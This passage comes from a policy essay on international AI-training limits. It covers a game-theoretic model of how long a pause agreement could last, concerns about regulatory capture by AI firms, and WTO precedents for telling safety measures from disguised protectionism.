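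If both countries pause, the gap between them stays fixed, but the time available to respond to cheating shrinks. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that started secret training on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader would have to discover the training and restart its own within that time.

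**Where the figure of 18.9 months comes from.** Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it advances secretly without being caught in time. A cheat who is caught ends up in a race, so cheating stops paying when the chance of discovery reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 32%.

If inspectors discover secret training at a rate of m cases a month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). A shorter response time therefore requires more intensive inspection. But neither country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, that budget pays for a rate of about 0.056 a month, which takes 6.9 months to give a 32% chance of discovery. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating costs more than the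 countries will pay.

The table shows how far this date moves when Gan changes one assumption.

| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting development takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
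| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but no help from it | Cannot start |

Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind these payoffs, and he does not offer 18.9 months as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. His results are more useful for showing what would lengthen or shorten an agreement. Cheaper monitoring extends it, while faster growth in computing power shortens it. A treaty that also limited chip production would slow that growth, but users of existing models would have less inference capacity.

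The model also assumes that a temporary lead is worth having. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if it could do something decisive while it was ahead. Even an agreement that deters cheating gives limited protection, because with a 32% chance of discovery, about two in three secret programmes would go unnoticed until it was too late.

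Gan's results help explain the tension in Amodei's plan. Halving what the follower learns from the leader lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, which gives the United States more time to react. But the more certain the United States is to win a race, the less China gains by agreeing not to have one. If the leader expected to get 60% of the control in a race, the agreement could hold only until month 2.9. Gan varies these two effects separately, so his model does not show whether tighter controls would help or hurt an agreement overall.

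### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no developer near the frontier, so they would not be choosing between first and second place. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how many American policymakers treat AI as a contest that one side must win, and notes the consequences for the rest of the world when companies in two countries are so far ahead. China presents itself as a partner for countries without frontier developers. In the summer of 2026 it launched an international organisation for AI cooperation with about thirty members, according to Infobae. Yet a cap would protect China's position, along with that of the United States.

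A cap would stop more countries from building a frontier model, though few could have afforded to build one soon. Some are closer to that point than others. Under the MIRI draft, for example, Saudi Arabia's Aramco could keep the large model it has already trained but never train another of that size. Buyers everywhere would also lose the competition that new developers might have brought.

Losing political control could matter more than losing a model. Under the MIRI draft, a university in Brazil or India would need American and Chinese approval for a medium-sized training run, even if its own government welcomed it. Neither country would have a seat on the governing council at first.

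Continued access to existing models would still be very valuable, particularly where few businesses use AI yet. Suppose full use of today's models would raise any country's GDP by 10%. A rich country that has already gained six points has four left, while a poorer country that has gained one has nine left. Under a cap, the poorer country could then narrow the gap for several years. This depends on whether it has the electricity, equipment and trained staff to use the models, and whether the models work in its languages. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training would leave some room for adding a language.

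Most of the leading Chinese developers release their best models openly, as 80,000 Hours notes, and nobody can take back a copy that a ministry has downloaded. Access to a model that runs on an American company's computers is less secure because it depends on the American government's consent, as foreign customers learned when Fable 5 was suspended. Rivalry between the United States and China gives other countries some protection. When Huawei bid to build AI data centres for Egypt, the American government hurried to make a counteroffer, according to NDTV. This competition would continue under a cap on training, because countries would still need data centres for inference.

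Friedrich List, a German economist, complained in 1841 that Britain had built up its industry behind tariffs and then recommended free trade to everyone else, kicking away the ladder it had climbed. A cap on training invites the same complaint, because the leading companies trained ever larger models without a limit and would keep them. The comparison is strongest if the cap is well below the level of existing models, and weaker if it is at that level, since latecomers could still catch up to it. The cases also differ because Britain kept growing after it began recommending free trade, whereas a uniform cap would stop the leaders from training anything larger.

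The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar objection by giving developing countries ten more years to comply and money for new equipment. Extra time would be much riskier for AI if a single model could cause a catastrophe, because a developer could move its largest training run to an exempt country. Governments would have to offer latecomers something other than permission to train, such as chips for running models, a vote on changes to the cap, and a form of access to the best existing models that Washington or Beijing could not cut off by order.

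## Do AI firms use safety rules to hold back competitors?

Latecomer countries fear that a limit on training would protect whoever is already ahead, and many startups and their investors fear it would protect the leading AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for rules on their own industry, and critics suspect them of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Economists have argued about this kind of behaviour for more than fifty years, mostly using examples from industries such as oil, trucking and liquor.

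### Why a business might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry that asks the state for money has to share it with every new company that claims some, so it prefers a rule that keeps newcomers out. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would seek such a rule, and that customers would pay for it through higher prices. For example, the US board that regulated airlines had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

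Some of his evidence comes from the details of rules. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads can't explain that difference.

Stigler thought small companies often have more political influence than their output would suggest, so the largest do not always win. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

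Stigler's article is the standard source for the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. ProMarket says his most famous claim goes too far. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a weaker version, which the economist Sam Peltzman defends. A rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large companies. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established drug company can afford it more easily than a small one. The US banking reforms of 2010 likewise led many smaller banks to leave the market.

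Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and was surprised to find that industries did not always oppose costly rules. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can take sales from legal sellers, who have to close. The Baptists may still be sincere, and right about alcohol. The theory predicts that a rule will do well politically when people with a public aim and a business with a private one both want it. An AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger if its staff fear a catastrophe and its shareholders would gain from a rule meant to prevent it.

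Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, show how a dominant company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. It doesn't need to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of business. The rule is certain to pay if

rise in the market price > rise in the dominant company's average cost.

Suppose a safety standard raises small producers' costs by $4 per unit, the dominant company's costs by $1, and the market price by $3. The dominant company then earns $2 more per unit, while small producers earn $1 less and customers pay $3 more. On this theory, the dominant company should support the standard and small producers should oppose it. Similarly, DuPont supported a global limit on CFCs, whose substitutes only a few large producers could make.

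Much of the cost of a training licence would be fixed, meaning it would not depend on how much the developer sells. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that earlier research focused on costs that rise with output. A fixed cost does not make the next sale more expensive, so a company that stays in business has no direct reason to raise its price. A fixed cost helps the leaders mainly when it forces a small competitor to close or keeps one from starting.

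### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration on many subjects.

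A week later, Dario Amodei gave a more specific answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He says that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. He adds that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a good reply about startups that build products on Claude, but a weaker one about a startup that wants to train a competing model.

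The argument resumed in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei responded to criticism made on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China. Kahn accepts that large companies can comply more cheaply than small ones, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

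By December, Sacks was objecting to the cost per model. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, quotes him as saying that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs, particularly if they sell "a single model family", but that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If every custom model needed a $50,000 assessment, a company with 200 of them would pay $10 million, while a laboratory could spread the cost of one assessment over millions of customers. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers every model, but it has little force against a rule limited to frontier models unless the regulator treats each adapted copy as a new model.

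Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' public statements, distrusts Anthropic for similar reasons but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A government that distrusts a company's advice because of the company's interests can still adopt a rule without letting the company help write it.

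### The interests of those who oppose limits

The companies that resist limits also have money at stake. Amodei's call for pacing won support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it. The Brussels Times calls the dividing line "commercial as much as philosophical". Nvidia might sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Meta was behind the leaders, and a company that is behind has more to lose if everyone slows down. Venture capitalists such as Sacks also generally do better when the startups they fund face fewer costs.

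The industry divided differently over open-weight models. In July 2026 Huang organised a letter urging the US government not to restrict them, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Meta signed, that Google and OpenAI joined after first abstaining, and that Anthropic never signed. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition, but said that he had never asked for one and that such protection had never been his goal.

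He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All of these could slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the American share of use fell from around 70% to about 30% in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash charged $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 charged $5, about 36 times as much. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, but they have a clear commercial reason to want their Chinese rivals slowed. Anthropic also gives up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, but that policy doesn't show which motive is behind its request for chip controls.

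### A $5 million developer and a $500 million developer

The text of a rule shows who would have to pay, whatever a company intends. The table uses an illustrative cost of $1 million per model, regardless of size, for a risk assessment, an outside audit and paperwork. It shows this cost as a share of the training budget and compares it with a fee that rises with the size of the training run.

| Rule | Developer with a $5 million budget | Developer with a $500 million budget |
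|---|---|---|
| Licence for every developer | 20% | 0.2% |
| Same duties, only for the largest developers | 0% | 0.2% |
| Fee of 1% of training costs, for every developer | 1% | 1% |

The universal licence is a hundred times greater burden for the small developer. Waiting for it could cost the developer even more. If it spends $2 million a month on staff and rent, a three-month wait would cost $6 million, more than its whole training budget. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it waited.

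A high enough threshold removes this burden. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its rated speed, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 FLOP and $500 million about 3.6×10^26. The smaller run is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, while the larger run exceeds both. But the MIRI draft would make even the smaller run illegal. As computing gets cheaper, developers with modest budgets will begin to cross the fixed thresholds in existing laws.

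A revenue floor keeps protecting smaller developers. Illinois's SB 315, like the main duties in SB 53, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a startup with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a very large model. SB 53 partly addresses this by applying some reporting duties to any developer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, whatever its revenue.

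These laws do not fit Sacks's charge that Anthropic is using regulation to crush startups. They fit better with the theory that a dominant company supports rules that burden its large competitors. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would formalise what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing. Salop and Scheffman would expect a dominant company to choose a standard that costs its supporters almost nothing, and this one would most burden another large developer that had spent less on safety. But a careful company would also want this law if less careful ones were undercutting it, so Anthropic's support doesn't reveal its motive. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Amodei as not wanting to "even just be accused of stifling competition".

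A cap on training compute set below what existing models used would protect the leading firms far more than any of these laws, even without a licence fee.

### What Anthropic's proposals would cost Anthropic

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published at the end of November 2026, asks for much more than SB 53. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability levels if their safeguards were inadequate. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. A company that finished three frontier models a year would spend at least 180 days unable to use its newest model to build the next one, while a startup that trains no frontier models would be unaffected.

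Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It is asking for a law requiring a wait at least four times as long as its own 14 days. That request is reasonable if waiting alone would let less careful companies overtake it, but it would also suit a company that wanted to hold back its rivals.

It is hard to tell how much the voluntary delay costs Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, observes that no outsider saw the original schedule and that Anthropic's products kept arriving on time. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose about 7% on the morning the news came out, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. But Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures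 could slow the company relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real.

Stronger evidence against the charge is that Amodei supports terms that would leave Anthropic itself exposed. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei also says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company that wanted regulation for its own benefit would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who follows it.

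Anthropic's private lobbying was less demanding. The draft bill it showed members of Congress would have overridden some state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the draft lacked the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had always set as its condition for overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants and that it would revise the section on state law. That section would have protected Anthropic from regulators more than from competitors, so it supports a different suspicion from the one Sacks raised.

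A long halt would be an expensive way to hold back competitors. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, frontier laboratories lose 69% of their value at once, more than any other group of companies. The capture theory is therefore more plausible for licences, audits and restrictions on open-weight models than for a strict cap on everyone's training.

### Campaign money and the European precedent

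Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some members of Congress suspect AI companies of trying to control a market they already dominate. In one New York race, groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting the state legislator Alex Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who benefited from rival groups' attacks on Bores. One of those groups, Leading the Future, has links to OpenAI.

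Anthropic was reportedly earning $65 billion a year by the summer, so $40 million is less than six hours of its revenue. The company could afford to spend that out of conviction, but it would also be a cheap investment if a favourable law brought in even slightly more business. The spending on opposite sides is more informative, because it counts against the idea that the leading developers have a common plan to shut others out. The two companies do agree on some things. Both backed AI bills in California in 2026, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on superintelligence the same day Amodei's second essay came out.

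Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, got European governments to take its side against regulation. That November, near the end of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Mistral had lobbied against the rules with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The French and German governments also hoped their own developers could catch up with American ones.

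The final law kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, far more than Mistral had used for its first model. Three governments had backed a company less than a year old, which fits Stigler's finding about small refineries better than the idea that the largest companies always get the rules they want. Like large companies that want regulation, Mistral had presented its commercial interest as a public one, arguing for European independence from American technology, though a few months later it announced a partnership with Microsoft.

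## How can a safety measure be told from protection in disguise?

Anthropic and Mistral each gave public reasons for a position that would have helped its business, and outsiders can't tell whether those reasons or the business interest mattered more. Trade tribunals face the same difficulty when a government restricts imports and says it is protecting health, the environment or its security. They mostly judge the measure rather than the motive, by looking at whom it covers, whom it exempts, and what the government could have done instead.

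Most of the law comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Members promise to treat one another's goods equally, to treat imports no worse than domestic goods, and not to ban or ration imports or exports. When a member complains, a panel of experts decides whether a measure breaks one of these promises. If it does, the government can still defend the measure under Article XX, which covers aims such as health, or under Article XXI, which covers security.

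### How a panel examines a health or environmental measure

A panel starts with the measure's aim. Article XX lists the accepted aims, which include protecting human life and health, conserving natural resources and protecting public morals. A measure that serves none of them has no defence under the article.

A government that defends a measure on health grounds must then show that the measure is "necessary". The panel weighs the importance of the aim and the measure's contribution to it against how much the measure restricts trade. It also considers less restrictive alternatives that the complaining country proposes. Suppose a country bans imported toys because some contain lead paint, and the ban prevents 100 poisonings a year. If testing each shipment would also prevent 100, the ban isn't necessary. If testing would prevent only 60, the government can keep the ban, because it may choose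 how much protection it wants.

Under the article's opening clause, even a necessary measure loses its defence if the government applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. According to a guide from Japan's trade ministry, METI, the exceptions carry conditions because governments could otherwise use aims such as conservation as a pretext for protectionism. The panel considers this clause last because it can't tell whether an exemption is arbitrary until it knows what the measure is for.

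The WTO's agreement on services has similar exceptions, as IISD's *Environmental exceptions* notes. They matter for AI because most customers buy access to a model running on someone else's computers.

### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new outer layer, to reduce the harm that waste tyres do to health and the environment. The European Communities challenged the ban at the WTO in 2005. According to a summary in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, accepted in 2007 that the ban was necessary and that none of the alternatives the Europeans suggested was reasonably available.

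Brazil still lost because of two exceptions to its ban. It had exempted some countries in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, and its courts had let some importers bring in used tyres. The Appellate Body judged these exceptions by the aim of the ban, which could not justify the difference in treatment because a tyre from a neighbouring country eventually becomes waste just as a European one does. It found arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and a disguised restriction on trade.

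Brazil's exceptions were enough to defeat its defence, without any proof that its concern about waste was insincere. Brazil could have answered the objection by removing the exceptions and keeping the ban. A government that limited AI training at home but exempted developers in allied countries would face the same objection, unless those developers' models were less dangerous.

In a recent American case, the stated aim didn't fit the measure. The Inflation Reduction Act gave clean-energy projects extra tax credits for using American-made content. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) reports that a WTO panel found several breaches of trade rules in January 2026. A wind turbine cuts emissions by the same amount wherever its parts come from, so climate policy would have been a weak defence of the American-content condition. ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean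 Energy Incentives* reports that the United States instead relied entirely on public morals, arguing that the credits protected Americans from China's "non-market and trade distorting behaviour". The panel rejected this argument and recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by October 1, 2026.

### Why security claims are different

Article XXI lets a country take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must either concern nuclear materials or trade in arms and other goods that supply a military, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The article has no clause against disguised restrictions, and the words "which it considers" leave much of the judgment to the government.

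The drafters of the security exception knew that countries might use it to disguise protection. *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* (Alexander, 2023) quotes an American negotiator who said in 1947 that the exception must not be too tight, but warned against measures with a commercial purpose "under the guise of security". The chairman of the talks thought the only guarantee against abuse would be the spirit in which countries read the text.

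Two early disputes resemble today's argument about AI. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences. The United States replied that the licences applied only to a small group of goods with military uses, and the other countries rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes and boots, saying it needed a minimum level of domestic production in case of war. Its trading partners called this a pretext, since Sweden had offered no detailed economic justification and had acted at a time of high unemployment. Sweden eventually withdrew the limits under political pressure. Its argument could have justified protecting nearly any industry, because almost everything a country makes, including shoes, matters in a war.

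### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit

No WTO panel ruled on the security exception until 2019. From 2016, Russia required Ukrainian goods travelling by road or rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic to detour through Belarus, and it banned the transit of some goods. Ukraine complained, and Russia answered that a panel had no power to review a security claim. The United States, a third party in the case, also opposed review.

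The panel in the WTO's *Russia* (2019) held that a government can't decide for itself whether an emergency exists. An emergency generally means armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough by themselves. Relations between Russia and Ukraine qualified because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict and other countries had imposed sanctions.

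A government can generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and can't simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The less an emergency resembles war, the more precisely the government has to explain what it is protecting. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect that interest. If the measure passes this low test, the government alone decides whether it is necessary.

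The WTO panel accepted Russia's restrictions as security measures. Ukraine argued that they were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union, and the panel agreed that the 2016 measures were a direct response to that agreement. But it also found that Ukraine's choice of the EU could not reasonably be separated from the events that led to the emergency. A measure with an obvious economic trigger can therefore still qualify as a security measure. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note, calls the outcome unusual for a WTO dispute because the panel found no breach by Russia. WTO members adopted the panel's report three weeks after its publication.

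### The American steel and aluminium duties

In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium and said they protected national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained. The United States maintained that only it could judge its security, but *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2023) notes that the United States also argued in its closing statements that an emergency existed. Its evidence included statements from an OECD meeting and a G7 summit about global excess steelmaking capacity.

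In December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States. In the report on China's complaint, WTO (2022), the panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations, so the security exception did not apply. The panel also found that exempting Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea broke the promise to treat members equally. Russia had won with a brief explanation because armed conflict made its security interests obvious, while the United States faced a problem in the world steel market, which is much closer to an ordinary economic dispute.

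The Office of the US Trade Representative rejected the rulings on the same day, saying that the United States would keep the duties and "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" (USTR, 2022). The government then appealed, although it had blocked the appointment of appellate judges for years, leaving nobody to hear the case. *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置* (小林, 2024) explains that WTO members therefore never adopted the report. The United States also appealed the ruling on clean-energy credits in the same way, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026).

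In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023), Ambassador María Pagán objected that the reports would let a country act only after irreparable damage. This matters for AI because a limit on training is useful only if it comes before the catastrophe. The Russian ruling weakens this objection, since it also counts latent conflict and heightened tension as emergencies. Article XX requires no emergency at all, so a government that wants to prevent a danger to life can act early if it applies its rule evenly. It has to rely on Article XXI only if it also wants to single out a rival.

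Pagán proposed a different remedy for countries that lose trade because of someone else's security measures. They could claim that the measure deprived them of benefits they had reason to expect, without asking a panel to rule it illegal. The country that imposed the measure could keep it, and the two sides would rebalance their trade concessions. For chip controls, this would let the two sides argue about compensation without arguing about motive. But it would also let a rich country hold back a competitor as long as it compensated them.

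### China's complaint about chip controls

China opened WTO case DS615 against the American chip controls on December 12, 2022, three days after the steel rulings. Its commerce ministry said the case was a way to defend China's legitimate interests and that the controls threatened global supply chains, according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the provisions China relies on. Under GATT, these are the duties to treat trading partners equally (Article I:1), to publish trade rules (Article X:1) and to administer them impartially (Article X:3), and the ban on restricting exports by means other than taxes (Article XI:1). China also relies on Article 2 of the agreement on investment measures, Article 28 of the agreement on intellectual property, which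 covers patent rights, and Article VI of the agreement on services.

A complaint begins with consultations. If they fail, the complaining country can request a panel after 60 days, as Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *China initiates dispute regarding Indian measures on solar cells and modules* explains. In January 2026 the American government still listed DS615 as pending. The latest entries in that listing were from February 2023, when the government replied to requests from Russia and Chinese Taipei to join the consultations. The case had apparently not advanced in almost three years.

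If a panel did hear the case, the United States could argue that the controls concern goods that supply China's military. That argument is much stronger when the buyer is a weapons laboratory than when it is an online shop, because the WTO panel in the Russian case said that "relating to" requires a close and genuine connection between a measure and its aim. The United States could also argue that its relations with China amount to an emergency. If a panel accepted that, the controls would probably pass the plausibility test, since advanced chips can help to design weapons. The sales that Washington allowed in return for a share of the revenue would be harder to defend as a good-faith security policy. If the United States lost and appealed again, the ruling would change little in practice.

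### Four tests for a limit on AI

No tribunal is known to have ruled on a limit on AI training, so its legal position depends on analogy with other cases. Those cases suggest some tests that a government, or a rival suspicious of it, could use. These tests are stricter than Article XXI because they apply even when a government says that security is at stake.

One test is whether the rule binds its author as much as it binds others. Brazil's tyre ban and the American steel duties were both faulted for their exemptions. Even a rule that is worded equally fails this test if its author already has what the rule forbids others to build.

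**Does the threshold follow danger or market position?** A government can ask whether it would choose the same threshold if its own industry were the weaker one. It also helps to look at why the government changes the threshold. New evidence about dangerous models is a safety reason, while a competitor's commercial success is not.

One test is whether a less restrictive measure could have given the same protection against harm. A critic who proposes audits instead of a ban therefore has to show that audits would prevent the same harm.

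**Does the rule end once the risk has been dealt with?** Alexander recounts that Ghana boycotted Portuguese goods in 1961 because of the war in Angola and lifted the boycott after the war ended. Sweden's case for making its own shoes had no such end point. This test goes beyond the law, since the panel in the Russian case required only that a government take its measure during the emergency. A limit on AI training should state a condition for lifting it that someone other than its author can check.

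| Measure | Binds its author equally | Threshold follows danger | No less costly means | Ends when the risk is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform compute cap | In form, but leaders may keep larger models | Roughly | Disputed | Only if the treaty sets a condition |
| Training licence | Depends on who receives one | Yes, if the conditions concern safety | Disputed | Yes, for each approved run |
| Chip controls on China | No | In part | Disputed | No stated condition |
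| Slowdown with chip controls | No, each side bears a different limit | In part | Disputed | Possibly for the slowdown, not for the controls |

### Applying the tests

A uniform compute cap does best on equal treatment, because the same limit applies in California and Beijing. But a low cap that spares existing models, like the one in the MIRI draft, favours the current leaders. Scher and colleagues set that cap low for safety reasons, though nobody can show that it is the right level.

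Whether a cap is necessary depends on where the danger comes from. Safeguards on sales could be a less costly way to protect against malicious customers, but they would not protect against a model that does harm during training. Scher and colleagues' condition for ending the cap, reliable control of a superintelligent system, concerns safety, but governments would need an agreed way to tell when researchers had met it.

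The same licensing rules can be fair or protectionist in practice, because much depends on the officials who issue the licences. Their decisions provide evidence of which is happening. Suppose 20 domestic and 20 foreign developers apply with similar safety results, and the regulator approves 18 of the domestic developers and eight of the foreign ones. The regulator would then have to identify a danger, missed by the tests, that explains the difference. Waiting times should be compared too, since delay can do as much commercial damage as refusal. Fixed compliance costs can also favour large companies, though a high threshold for requiring a licence avoids most of that problem. The restriction ends for each developer once it meets the licence conditions, but reporting and audits would be less costly wherever they gave the same protection.

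Chip controls fail the test of equal treatment, since American developers may train models of any size. That doesn't prove protectionism, because an arms embargo doesn't bind the country that imposes it either. The other tests are therefore more revealing. The thresholds measure a chip's performance, which is related to danger, but the government could adjust them as Chinese suppliers improve either to stop restricting chips that China can already make or to preserve a commercial lead. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead fits the second explanation. It also fails the test of an end, because it sets no point at which the controls would be lifted.

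The need for the controls depends on whether officials can tell military from civilian use, which is disputed. If they could do so with inspections or location checks, the United States could protect itself and sell far more.

Amodei's plan to combine slower American development with tighter chip controls gets a mixed result. American companies would accept a real limit, which they don't under the present controls. But China would face a different limit, and couldn't escape it by promising to slow down too. Supporters would say the controls are necessary because a slower leader would otherwise be overtaken. ChinaTalk's estimates weaken that argument and Gan's model supports it. However, the case for pairing the two policies depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones, which neither ChinaTalk nor Gan has measured.

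The plan would be better if its two parts depended on each other. A law could end the added chip controls whenever American companies stopped pacing, and could exempt any country that accepted the same limits and let inspectors check them. The Montreal Protocol offered a similar exemption to countries that had not joined it. China could still doubt American intentions, but it would have a way to get the chips regardless of how the US government viewed Chinese industry.
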